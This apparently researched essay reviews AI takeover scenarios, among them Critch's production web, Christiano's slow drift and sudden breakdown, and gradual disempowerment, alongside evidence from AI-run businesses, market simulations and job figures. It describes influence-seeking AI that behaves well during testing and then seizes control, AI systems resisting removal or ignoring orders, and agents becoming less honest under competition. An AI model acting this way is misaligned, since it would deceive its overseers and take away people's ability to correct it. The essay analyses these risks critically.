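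Even in finance, the power to halt trading is limited. An exchange can stop trading in shares, but investors can still sell currencies, cryptocurrencies or foreign futures elsewhere. Chilton describes how, during the flash crash, traders who profit from price differences spread the disruption from one market to others within minutes. Breeden warned that authorities should expect disruption to hit several firms at once more often, and asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukraine's banks have prepared to do during the war.

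The five-second pause was automatic. People kept control because they had decided years earlier what the exchange's computers should do if prices fell too fast, and had given them the power to do it. Other sectors could also choose limits in advance, as AWS did for its load balancers after its 2025 outage. A bank, for example, could cap how much money an agent may move in an hour. But someone has to know which quantity to limit and have authority over everyone who contributes to it. In financial markets, people learned much of what to limit from the crashes of 1987 and 2010, which the markets survived.

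## Loss of control through competition between automated companies

Nobody can halt all business between companies the way an exchange can halt trading. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that humanity could lose control of an automated economy, and eventually die out, without any single AI, company or person causing it. A "multipolar" world has many powerful AI systems instead of one.

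### The production web

In Critch's main story, an AI assistant for managers analyzes a company's accounts, messages and working routines and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and at some companies it replaces the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mostly with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robotic manufacturers, so together they can make almost everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web. One member develops an AI engineer that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

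Each company now aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry. Its real goals are encoded in the opaque parameters of AI models, which developers trained on whatever business practices worked well early on. People benefit at first because goods become very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Competition law is little help because it depends on showing harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices. Even company directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

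By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not. People lose control well before that, when they can no longer stop the companies or survive without them.

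Critch's fast version, the "flash economy", takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for building automated businesses that negotiate deals in a new digital currency. Five such businesses exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and food, and with news stories that they select to make themselves look good. Early in the second year, they start building factories that each produce five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

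People fail to act for different reasons in the two versions. In the slow version, governments have years to respond but fear losing business to countries with looser rules, while in the fast version they have too little time to organise. The fast version is also possible only if machines overcome the construction delays that limit growth in most economic forecasts.

Critch's "flash war" scenario is faster still. Two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and a faulty detection system sets off a war that kills everyone. The weapons launch automatically in one variant, and officers follow public orders to retaliate in the other.

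### Outcomes that survive a change of participants

These stories share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one whose outcome persists no matter which participants are replaced. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Keeping one member away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading everyone to eat elsewhere.

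In the production web, competitive pressure to produce plays this role. A company that refuses to automate loses customers to one that does. Critch retells the story in two other ways. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the other, banks automate to keep up, governments demand detailed reports, and some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. All three variants end the same way.

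This suggests two remedies, and Critch thinks both are necessary. Developers can make each AI system give more weight to people's interests, and governments or industries can reduce the competitive pressure on companies to leave people out. Critch also points out that such processes can be beneficial, as in organisations whose safety routines work no matter who is on duty.

The variants work better as illustrations of the idea than as evidence for it, because Critch chose how each one ends. To show that a real process is robust, someone would have to change a participant and observe the same outcome again.

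### The argument and Christiano's objection

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies run by AI outcompete companies run by people.
2. Automated companies can supply one another with what they need to keep operating.
3. What these companies do with their resources departs from human interests.
4. No regulator can stop them before stopping them becomes ruinous or impossible.

The third premise matters most, because a company that still does what its owners ask remains under their control, no matter how few people work there. Paul Christiano, whose argument for a gradual takeoff started much of this debate, disputed the premise soon after the essay appeared.

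Christiano accepts that competition would push companies to automate, trade in the same network and invest very efficiently, but he argues that a company with aligned AI could do all this equally well. Competition dictates how a company earns money, but not what it ultimately does with the proceeds. An aligned company would still pass them to its shareholders or spend them as shareholders wished. If drinking water ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure water for people as to secure electricity for machines. An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the directors where events were heading, since it would be trying to avoid disaster as much as they were.

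Christiano thinks companies that spend some of their income on people are at only a tiny disadvantage against those that reinvest everything. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and another saves 95%, the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is just under a third. Under the same assumption, an owner who saved only half would keep about 1% of the original share, so the argument relies on human needs costing little compared with total output. They probably would in an economy thousands of times larger than today's, though perhaps not in the early years.

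Christiano concludes that the production web scenario requires misaligned AI systems. For it to happen, a person who wanted production as a means to other things must at some point have handed power to an AI that pursues production for its own sake. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, likewise classify the scenario as a failure to train AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

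### Critch's reply

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound. If a system keeps 99.99% of its alignment at each step, it has 37% left after 10,000 steps. This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects the errors, so Critch has to explain why companies would stop correcting them.

He imagines an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down and rivals pull ahead, so the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them, even after it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but none can get the others to agree.

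Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival companies each earn 10 if both hold the meetings and 8 if neither does, because unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes. If only one company drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. Each company earns 2 more by dropping the meetings, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10. An agreement would solve the problem, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. For this reason, Critch thinks additional researchers would do more good by helping AI-run companies and countries bargain than by working on alignment, which companies already have commercial reasons to pursue.

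Christiano considers the AI in this story clearly misaligned, because it keeps the directors satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want. The payoff example partly supports him, since a perfectly aligned chief executive would make the same decisions with or without meetings, and dropping them would do no harm. But Critch's argument applies even if the AI isn't badly misaligned at the start, as long as companies deploy it once it is reliable enough to be profitable and accept a little less oversight each year.

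Critch also argues that businesses with the simple goal of producing more have an advantage, because they can easily cooperate with one another, while people with many different values struggle to agree. Christiano asked why American companies would share their methods with Chinese ones, since companies that charged for their knowledge would do better than those that gave it away. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but companies that serve their owners could make the same deal, so it gives no clear advantage to companies that pursue production for its own sake.

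Harm to outsiders is a harder case for Christiano. If several companies share a water source, each can serve its own shareholders faithfully by pumping as much as possible, and together they may drain it even though no AI has disobeyed its owner. Preventing this requires a government or an agreement, which makes the fourth premise relevant.

The researcher Carl Shulman disputed that premise in the same discussion. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. He argued that a few governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would tell their leaders that they too would die without a slowdown. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep reducing their control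 over technology until humanity died out this century. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single AI.

Christiano disputes the third premise unless alignment fails, and Shulman disputes the fourth, provided leaders have AI advisers they can trust. Critch defends both by arguing that companies and governments may fail to cooperate. If alignment fails, Christiano is also pessimistic about the fourth premise. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated the world's work to roughly 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the decision.

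### A gradual transition with an abrupt end

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described how misaligned AI might take control without a sudden leap in ability. It divides the process into two parts, a slow drift and a sudden breakdown.

The gradual loss of control begins because AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented. AI used to reduce the reported number might at first help catch more criminals, but later discourage complaints or hide failures because that is easier. Similar problems arise when companies measure success by profits and legislatures by public approval. People notice some of these failures and improve the measures, which helps for a while. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct without more AI, which also pursues something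 measurable. People may be getting richer throughout, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well during testing. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would by default. They would provide useful services and give sensible advice as long as good behaviour was the best way to gain influence.

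Their behaviour could then change abruptly even if everything else changed gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continued good behaviour is worth 1 to such a system, a successful attempt to seize control is worth 10, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. Good behaviour is the better choice until the chance of success passes 10%. As society comes to depend on AI, that chance might rise slowly from 2% to 9% without any visible effect. At 11%, every system that makes the same calculation would try to seize control.

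Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are least able to recover. A few automated systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations unlike those in their training, and they fail too. Software outages have spread in similar ways, but engineers could repair them. In Christiano's scenario, capable systems that seek influence would remain and resist removal. He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders discover that their automated forces ignore an order.

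A long period without disasters would therefore be weak evidence of safety. *What failure looks like* notes that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that persuades them to take the danger seriously. However, the second part relies on AI systems that can hide their aims from every test people devise. It also requires many of them to act at about the same time, because a system that acted alone too early would reveal the others.

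### What slow and fast scenarios have to assume

Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios by speed, by whether one AI or many took control, and by what the AI was trying to do. Martin later examined what each scenario requires of people and machines. Five of the seven show the main differences.

| Scenario | Pace | Why people do not stop it | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
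| One superintelligent AI | Very fast | They have no time after its release | Take over from almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Months | It brings quick benefits and has no centre to shut down | Build and defend its own facilities |
| Production web | Years | Competition is very strong and goods are cheap | Use the industries it already runs |
| Drift towards measurable goals | Years | Profits are high and few disasters are visible | Nothing dramatic, because people hand over power |
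| Sudden chain of failures | Years, then abrupt | Competition outweighs the harm already visible | Strike when people are already vulnerable |

A fast takeover by a single superintelligence assumes extraordinary abilities, since the AI begins with few resources and faces opposition almost immediately. A slow scenario such as the production web can involve weaker AI, because people have already given it factories, money and authority. But it requires a strong assumption about institutions, because there must be some reason that companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years, perhaps after several accidents.

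Countries have held back from using some dangerous technologies but not others. Governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even where they might have helped, partly because the consequences would have been immediate and obvious. But countries kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change, because the benefits came at once and the damage came later, often to other people. The production web scenario resembles fossil fuel use until near its end.

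Slow scenarios also depend on how well quick fixes work. If people can correct every fault as it appears, there is no disaster. If fixes never work, early accidents may frighten people into stopping. The danger is greatest when fixes work on today's AI and encourage people to give more power to later systems on which the same fixes fail.

In a survey that Clarke and Martin cite, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that an AI catastrophe had occurred and estimated the probability of each type. On average they gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's slow drift and 16% to his sudden breakdown. These researchers did not regard fast scenarios as the main danger, though the survey did not measure how likely any catastrophe is.

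### Companies run by AI

Critch's first premise is not yet true of whole companies. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI models run real businesses. In 2025 it helped Anthropic set up a small office shop run by an AI called Claudius. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used better models and put an AI chief executive in charge of Claudius. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half as the shop moved into profit, though the agents still had serious weaknesses.

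*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs went from that shop to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. In Stockholm, an AI called Mona arranged permits, electricity and job advertisements for a café but was much worse at running it. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 in about its first month. Some of that spending was for setup, but Mona also ordered tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves.

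In August, the AI manager of a San Francisco store recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. People still had the final decision, and according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), they reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal themselves.

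The latest test used some of the strongest public models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money within 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because it spent little and sold nothing.

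Few human founders would make a profit in just over three days either, so this test is weak evidence of how the businesses would have done in a year. The café and the stores are better evidence that AI still struggles to keep track of a business over weeks. But Critch's story begins with AI that helps managers, and a company with human managers and good AI tools could beat its rivals long before AI can run a company alone.

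### Markets made up of AI agents

The second premise requires automated companies to trade well with one another, and results from simulated markets are mixed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had some AI agents shop for consumers and others represent competing businesses. The best models came close to the maximum total benefit, but only when the search system worked ideally. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) ran auctions in which both buyers and sellers made offers, and compared language models with human traders and economic theory. The models did not reliably settle at the competitive price.

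Trade is harder when buyers can't judge what they need, as with car repairs. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents in the role of expert sellers were dishonest by default. In single encounters, agents were generally much worse than people at establishing cooperation. When they dealt with each other repeatedly, sellers cut their prices and customers returned, but one seller often attracted most of the customers. Trust would be a problem in a production web built from such agents, and the web might depend heavily on a few suppliers.

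Some experiments also suggest that AI-run companies can restrict competition without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which two such companies often settled into lasting and very unequal divisions of output. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* warns that high prices do not prove collusion, because agents can fail to reach the competitive price for other reasons.

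### Does competition make AI less aligned?

The third premise is the one Critch and Christiano disagree on, and two experiments come close to testing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win customers, votes or social media engagement from simulated audiences. After training with detailed feedback, one model won about 56% of sales contests against its earlier self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The other won 57.5% of social media contests, while disinformation in its posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

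Misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, but some increases were very small. Across 1,024 test products, there were only three or four more misleading sales pitches. In one case, disinformation fell by more than a quarter while engagement rose. The second model's pitches also became more misleading, although its sales barely rose. Rewarding success can evidently make a model less honest, but success did not always require dishonesty, as it would have to for honest companies to lose out.

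*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of aligned agents is itself aligned. Teams based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 acted as business consultants in ten scenarios drawn from real US enforcement cases, and as software developers in two others. In one software task, the team had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false stories attracted the most. For comparison, the same model also did each task alone.

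The teams met business goals better than the single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents. Some single agents had refused the task, but most of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Managers had split the work into narrow pieces without passing on the ethical limits. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

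This supports Critch's view that making each agent aligned is not enough. Results for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, however, support Christiano's view, because better alignment of individual agents closed most of the ethics gap between teams and single agents in two settings. The gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital treatment task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because teams and single agents improved equally. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap.

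All the agents in each team worked for one organisation and shared a goal, so the study tests coordination within a company, not competition between companies. A closer test of Critch's argument would have several such organisations compete for customers over many rounds, with each free to drop its ethical review. Researchers could then replace the first organisation that dropped the review with one that kept it. If the review disappeared again each time, even with well-aligned agents, the cause would be the competition rather than any one participant.

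## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a sudden event

Competition could push people out of government and culture as well as companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could gradually, and in the end permanently, lose its influence over all three, even if no AI seeks power and AI's abilities never make a sudden leap. This is the best-known argument that a gradual transition could still end in loss of control.

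### Why being needed matters

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government can't ruin its population without eventually ruining itself. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says civilisation serves human interests mostly because people are useful to it in these roles.

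AI could remove the need for human labor. Workers replaced by earlier machines moved on to other work, but if machines can do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, few jobs will remain to move to. People would then also have less deliberate control over the economy, because a strike does little harm to a company whose machines keep working, and people without wages have little to spend.

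Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it and pay to shape public opinion, which helps them grow richer. On this argument, people eventually cannot command resources or influence decisions, and have no way to recover that power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably and even grow richer while losing their say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

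If the argument is sound, a slow pace does not by itself make the transition safe. Extra time helps only while people can still act on what they learn, and gradual disempowerment reduces that ability year by year.

### A country where labour's share falls to a tenth

Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is equal to about 70% of output. In a hypothetical country with an output of 100, 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of companies, land and machines. AI then doubles output and cuts labour's share to 10%. The table uses invented rates, with the state taxing wages at 30% and capital income at 20%, workers spending 90% of their income and owners spending 40%.

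| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 |
| Workers' share of consumer spending | 77% | 20% |
| Output lost if a tenth of workers stop work | 6% | 1% |

In a hypothetical country, wages fall by two-thirds while the country becomes twice as rich. Government revenue rises from 26 to 42, but most of it now comes from capital owners. If they moved a tenth of their income abroad, the state would lose 9% of its revenue, up from 3% before the change. If a tenth of wages disappeared, it would lose 1%, down from 7%. The finance minister therefore has good reason to listen to capital owners before workers.

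Before automation, workers account for more than three-quarters of consumer spending, so most companies have to make things that workers want. Afterwards, workers account for a fifth of it, so companies have less reason to make what they want.

The last row of the table uses a standard growth model, in which labour's share of income equals the percentage by which output falls when 1% of labour is withdrawn. By that measure, strikes would do much less damage to output. But the model describes the long run. Over a few days, a strike by the last technicians at a power station could do enormous damage because no one could replace them in time. A few workers might therefore keep a lot of bargaining power while most have almost none.

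The state could easily afford to make up the lost wages, which would cost 40, or 22% of the owners' income. Workers would be as well off as before, but two-thirds of their income would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution fixes the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people living on a basic income might become full-time activists, since they could only get ahead by persuading the government to pay their group more.

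At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so this would be a gradual transition. People would notice wages falling by an average of 4.6% a year, but the fall might start late. If output first rose from 100 to 130 while labour's share slipped from 60% to 50%, total wages would rise from 60 to 65. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages also grow at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising pay in the early years is therefore weak evidence that workers will keep their bargaining power.

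### Would employers replace everyone?

The example assumes that employers replace most workers. Competitive pressure could lead them to do so, as in Critch's production web. Kulveit and colleagues point out that expectations alone can also speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, and employers will then have to automate it.

Law and taxation can give employers a further reason to choose AI over workers. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and her employer owes another $5,000 in payroll tax. The employer would save $2,000 by replacing her with an AI service that costs $53,000 and carries no such tax. Without the payroll tax, she would be $3,000 cheaper than the AI. Governments could remove this advantage by changing the tax rules.

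Rules that require human staff would be harder to maintain if AI could do the same work for $5,000, because the extra cost would tempt companies to evade them and other countries to do without them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps. But competition doesn't require a company to replace workers whom customers prefer to deal with.

### Living from ownership instead of wages

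The most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humanity would keep its economic power because humans own the machines by default. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have capable AI invest it for them.

In the example, households that live mainly from wages would break even if they owned about 29% of the country's capital. Their gains from capital would offset their lost wages, leaving their total income at about 71. In practice, most people own much less. The poorest 90% of American households hold roughly an eighth of all household-owned shares. If workers in the example owned an eighth of the capital, their income would fall from 65 to 42.5.

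Ownership would therefore protect humanity's total income much better than most people's incomes. The critic agrees, and expects extreme concentration of power in a small group rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, similarly warned in an interview with Qureshi that elites could gradually gain control of political and economic decisions without a coup.

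To spread ownership, the critic suggests that the state tax AI and use the money to give everyone a sum they must invest. People could spend only the returns, which would give them an income that did not depend on each year's government budget.

Kulveit replied that this income would still depend on the state, because property rights offer little protection unless the state enforces them. He also doubted that ordinary investors could keep up with an economy in upheaval, and noted that people may not control money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue for His Majesty, who has almost no say over it. Another participant, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A stock-market listing would remove that barrier, but it would not address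 the participant's other concern, that people who live on investments have less to fall back on than workers do. Workers can earn more if they lose their savings, and can withhold their labour if others treat them badly. A pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, and shareholders can rely only on the law.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems could accumulate their own wealth. The critic thinks that competition between copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save, and that governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. The other side replied that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. AI-run businesses might do the same, and might disguise their own consumption as investment to avoid tax. For AI systems to build wealth this way, the law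 would have to let them control property without a human owner, and legislators can still refuse to allow that.

### Lessons from oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from rents on oil or other resources rather than from their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use by the token, extends the comparison to governments that would live on revenue from AI. It urges governments to introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people.

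The historical evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. The effect of oil is hard to isolate because countries that find it also differ in other ways.

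Norway was a well-established democracy when companies discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. Kuwait also shares its oil wealth generously with its citizens, but in 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Kuwaitis kept their benefits but lost political influence, which resembles relative disempowerment. The contrast suggests that institutions matter a great deal and countries should strengthen them before the new revenue arrives.

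But Norway is only a partial counterexample to the argument. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them. No state has yet been able to do without nearly everyone's labour, including that of its soldiers and police, so there is no precedent for how one would behave.

People's political influence depends on their legal rights as well as their economic usefulness. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have no vote there. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians hesitate to cut their pensions because retirees vote in large numbers. Pensioners' influence still relies on a state that working people staff and pay for, so it is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need workers or their taxes.

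### Votes, soldiers and advisers

Some critics think politics can protect people after they lose their economic role. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs.

An election binds a government only if officials, courts and soldiers carry out the result. Today, people do this work and can refuse unlawful orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated security forces would obey them, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. People might keep voting while their votes had less and less effect.

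AI officials could also be more faithful to the law than human ones, depending on whom they obey. Kulveit replied to the critic that if government AI serves the state as an institution, human leaders end up approving decisions they no longer make, and if it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. The critic asked why AI that serves the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Designers could also require AI officials to follow court rulings and election results. That would address much of Kulveit's worry, provided people could check whether the systems complied.

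AI advisers might strengthen voters too. Few people read proposed laws, but everyone could have an assistant that explained how a bill would affect them and answered public consultations on their behalf. Leaders could ask truthful advisers whether their policies would end in disaster. One participant in the discussion objected that political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. The critic also conceded that companies might sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Even a perfect adviser could only inform voters that a law would harm them, which would not give them bargaining power if the government didn't need their support.

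The critic's best argument, like Shulman's answer to Critch, assumes that leaders will have truthful AI advisers. Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies, so they should be able to agree on limits that prevent their own disempowerment. The critic guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

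One of the paper's authors answered that leaders might knowingly trade the distant future for a century of wealth and power, or fail to agree on how to share the gains from cooperation. Both are possible, but neither explains why all the leaders would fail for decades. The claim that most people would lose influence is therefore better supported than the claim that everyone would, though the difference might hardly matter to people outside the small group at the top.

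### Culture and the links between losses

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as ideas and habits that compete to spread. Until now, these have all needed people to carry them, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea even if it harmed every person who adopted it. The critic considers this a good point but expects people to resist, because they can choose what to watch and read as long as they have money, and they will see who is doing badly and avoid copying those people.

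Kulveit answered that culture shapes what consumers want. Anonymous political accounts, some run by people with hardly any money, already influence very wealthy readers. So influence over culture doesn't simply follow wealth, contrary to what the critic assumed. This doesn't show that AI-made culture would turn against people, since human authors and companies direct most of it for now.

The links between the economy, culture and the state could also work in people's favour. Voters who lose income might elect a government that taxes AI, and the tax might pay for independent journalism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out organised resistance and the differences between countries. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States.

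Jedlička cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the film and television writers who won limits on AI through a strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects conflict to begin before AI takes over most work, because people act on what they believe is coming.

Past resistance to automation makes a smooth loss of power unlikely, but it does not show that future resistance would succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and Hollywood writers succeeded partly because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of leverage to disappear, so resistance should work best early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

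### When the loss becomes permanent

People can depend on AI without losing control to it, just as they depend on doctors and power companies but can replace them or change the rules they follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how the second condition might develop. Early adopters of AI become more successful, so others copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plunges, because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. In both cases, people can still intervene, but each attempt does them more harm than the last.

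High costs do not make reversal impossible, and the step from one to the other is the least developed part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues do not say where the point of no return lies, and list it among the questions that need research. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the slow pace will let people understand the problem better and respond as it appears, with AI's help. This is persuasive for damage that people can see and repair, but less so for lost skills, because training a new generation of experts takes years and requires teachers who still know the work.

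There is little historical evidence that rulers give up power quietly. Another participant in the discussion noted that English kings lost theirs through war and revolution. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II fled the country. But Charles needed taxes that Parliament could refuse, so his defeat also fits the premise that power tends to go to those whose contributions a state cannot do without.

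Estimates of the danger are personal judgements. Wiblin reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where "doom" means the destruction of much of what humanity values. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. It also notes that some people might welcome a society run well by benevolent AI.

### What the job figures show

Early labour data gives some support to the first step of the argument. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. The report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

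Most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the wider economy barely changed. This pattern is consistent with AI taking over junior work, but according to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that pre-pandemic growth would have continued.

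The evidence on call centres is less consistent. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also reports rapid growth in overseas call centres. Companies may be moving the remaining work to cheaper countries, or the sources may cover different jobs.

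Even clear job losses to AI would not prove that people had lost influence. Farming employed about two-fifths of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, but people found other work and labour's share of income stayed near 60%. Workers who lose their jobs also keep their votes, and may use them to demand higher taxes on AI. People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs, if they were employed only to approve AI's decisions.

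Job losses matter more if they weaken workers' bargaining position. Irwin and Brown quote the economic adviser Gene Sperling, who argues that tighter job markets give workers options and let them demand better wages and conditions. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. Those jobs could preserve some bargaining power, since people would notice if their town's carers went on strike, but jobs that a government created only to keep people busy would preserve very little.

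### Which measurements would settle more

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They also propose tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much of popular culture people still create, and whether voting still changes what governments do. The table lists tests of the argument based on some of these proposals.

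| What to measure | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls for years across many countries | It stays near 60% while AI use grows |
| Government policy where that share has fallen | Governments ignore majorities more often | Governments tax capital and raise benefits as voters ask |
| Ownership of AI companies | A shrinking group holds most of it | Most households hold a substantial stake |
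| Attempts to overrule or remove AI | They become rarer, slower and more expensive | Organisations do it regularly at a stable cost |

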